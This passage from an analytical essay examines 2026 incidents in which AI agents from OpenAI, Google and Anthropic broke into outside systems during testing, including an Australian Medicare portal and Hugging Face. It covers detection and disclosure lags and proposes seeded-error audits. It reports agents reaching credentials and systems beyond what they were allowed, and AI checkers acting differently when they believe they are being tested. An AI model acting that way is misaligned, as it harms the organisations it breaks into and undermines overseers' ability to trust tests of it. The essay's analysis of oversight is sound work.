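The Medicare case is the best documented. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia on 18 June, or 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on papers tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, so the detection lag was at most 55 days. OpenAI told the agency another 29 days later, by emailing a public address for security tips. Agency staff read the email a day and a half later and confirmed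 the vulnerability on 15 September.

According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) adds that OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian agencies. OpenAI's notice was still incomplete after the month of waiting. The email said the company's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's statement of 29 September said the model had accessed them. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, is quoted telling the inquiry it was better "to inform, even with partial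 information".

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and the next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity reached OpenAI's staff, and on 20 July they realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI had an earlier warning. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the first unusual activity by OpenAI's agents to 8 May, 72 days before the alert. On 4 July the agents caused an outage. Staff repaired it and closed the gap they found, but did not recognise the wider problem for another two weeks. As the official had done for Mara, they corrected the immediate fault without finding out how far it went.

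Google's incidents took longest to become public. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, and that Irregular, the testing firm involved, told the AI developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them (also covered in Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had seen no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended.

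Developers or their contractors found three of the four groups of incidents, and a victim found one. These discoveries were not independent, which weakens the count as evidence against the prediction that discovery will move outside the organisation. OpenAI found the Medicare access during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic began its own review two days after OpenAI disclosed that attack, and told Irregular on 27 July what it had found. Irregular warned the other developers in late July, so its warning was probably part of the same chain of events. One attack that a victim noticed therefore seems to have set off nearly all the searching. Without it, the April break-ins might still be unknown, since the two victims Anthropic reached had not detected them.

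The lags of up to four months are much shorter than those for pension or overdraft errors. This comparison makes AI look better than it should, because agents of this kind are recent and their errors have had little time to go unnoticed. OpenAI is now reviewing tests back to November 2025, which could reveal longer lags.

Detection lags also fell quickly once the companies knew what to look for. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* says that after adding live monitoring, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI also plans to alert its own staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if they don't resolve it. These measures should help with further break-ins, but they would not reveal that every system involved had misread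 a benefit rule.

### Predictions by type of error

The evidence is too mixed for a single prediction about AI-run organisations. It supports different ones for different errors:

| Type of error | Likely change in detection lag | Likely discoverer | What the prediction depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | Shorter | AI reviewer | The reviewer checks each case afresh |
| Coding mistakes, such as Mara's | Shorter | Internal testers | Somebody replays decisions with changed facts |
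| Wrong data about a person | Shorter if a payment stops, little change if it is slightly low | Victims, or checkers with the victim's documents | Checkers see more than the decider's file |
| Misread or outdated law | Longer | Lawyers, courts and ombudsmen | Nobody independent reads the Act when it changes |
| Errors in the applicant's favour | Longer | Internal auditors, if anyone | Nobody compares the program's inputs with the application |
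| Sudden, visible harm to many people | Shorter | Victims, through complaints | The organisation searches complaints and wants to know |

The prediction about misread law is the best supported. AI systems share misreadings, replay does not reveal them to a tester who believes the old rule, and outside lawyers have found several such errors. The prediction about coding mistakes depends on managers as much as on machines, since Commonwealth Bank could have tested its calculator in 2011 but didn't.

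If these predictions are right, the average lag in published records could fall while the true average rises. Take the earlier example, in which half the errors are visible and half are silent, and suppose AI cuts the mean lag for visible errors from one year to two months but raises it for silent errors from 11 years to 20. The true average rises from six years to about ten. But a researcher who looks at errors that all began four years ago, and counts only those that somebody has found, would see the average fall from about 14 months to about five months, and would wrongly report that AI had made organisations much quicker to find their mistakes.

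### Measuring the lag with seeded errors

The way around this is to plant mistakes whose starting dates somebody already knows. A seeded error is a known mistake that a tester puts into a system on purpose, to measure whether and how fast the organisation finds it. A test in a benefits agency could run as follows:

1. An outside auditor prepares 40 errors, ten each of four types: coding mistakes, wrong data, misread law and errors in the claimant's favour.
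2. The auditor installs them, at random dates, in a copy of the decision system that pays nobody. Real claimants receive decisions from the unaltered system.
3. The agency's checkers, human and AI, review decisions from both systems without knowing which is which.
4. The auditor records when somebody first queries an affected decision, when the agency recognises that the error is systemic, and when it proposes a correction that would work. The auditor also counts false alarms.
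5. Each error runs for 12 months or until the agency finds it.

The copy has no real victims, so the auditor would have to test the complaints channel by sending in complaints from invented claimants. The auditor would send many complaints about errors that claimants would easily notice, and few or none about errors they would be unlikely to notice. Repeating the test with different checkers would show what each adds. These could include an AI reviewer from the same supplier as the system that decides claims, an AI reviewer from another supplier, and five people who re-decide randomly chosen claims from the documents.

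The calculation has to include the errors that nobody finds. Suppose the agency finds 25 of the 40 after an average of four months and misses the other 15 for the full year. Reporting a lag of four months would repeat the mistake of studying only known cases. If the chance of discovery is constant, the better estimate is the total time that all the errors ran divided by the number found, which is (25 × 4 + 15 × 12) / 25 = 11.2 months. With so few errors the estimate is rough, and the true mean could plausibly be between about 8 and 17 months.

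Staff who know they are being tested will look harder than usual, so the measured detection times will probably be too short. AI checkers may also behave differently when tested. The models in Anthropic's incidents acted on their beliefs about whether their surroundings were real, and those beliefs were often wrong. A test that plants the Robodebt error would need to change its details, because a model that has read about the scandal may recognise income averaging without being any better at spotting unfamiliar errors.

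A harder problem is that an auditor can plant only mistakes that somebody already understands. In 2015 few auditors would have thought of planting an income-averaging error. The test can show that an organisation is slow to find familiar kinds of error, but a good result is weaker evidence that it would find unfamiliar ones quickly.

Even so, the results could be strong evidence for or against the pessimistic argument. If an AI-run office found misread laws as quickly as an office of clerks, the claim that its checkers share the deciders' faults would be much weaker. If each of the ten errors ran for 12 months without the office finding it, that would make 120 months in total, and the auditor could be 95% confident that the mean lag for such errors was at least 40 months.
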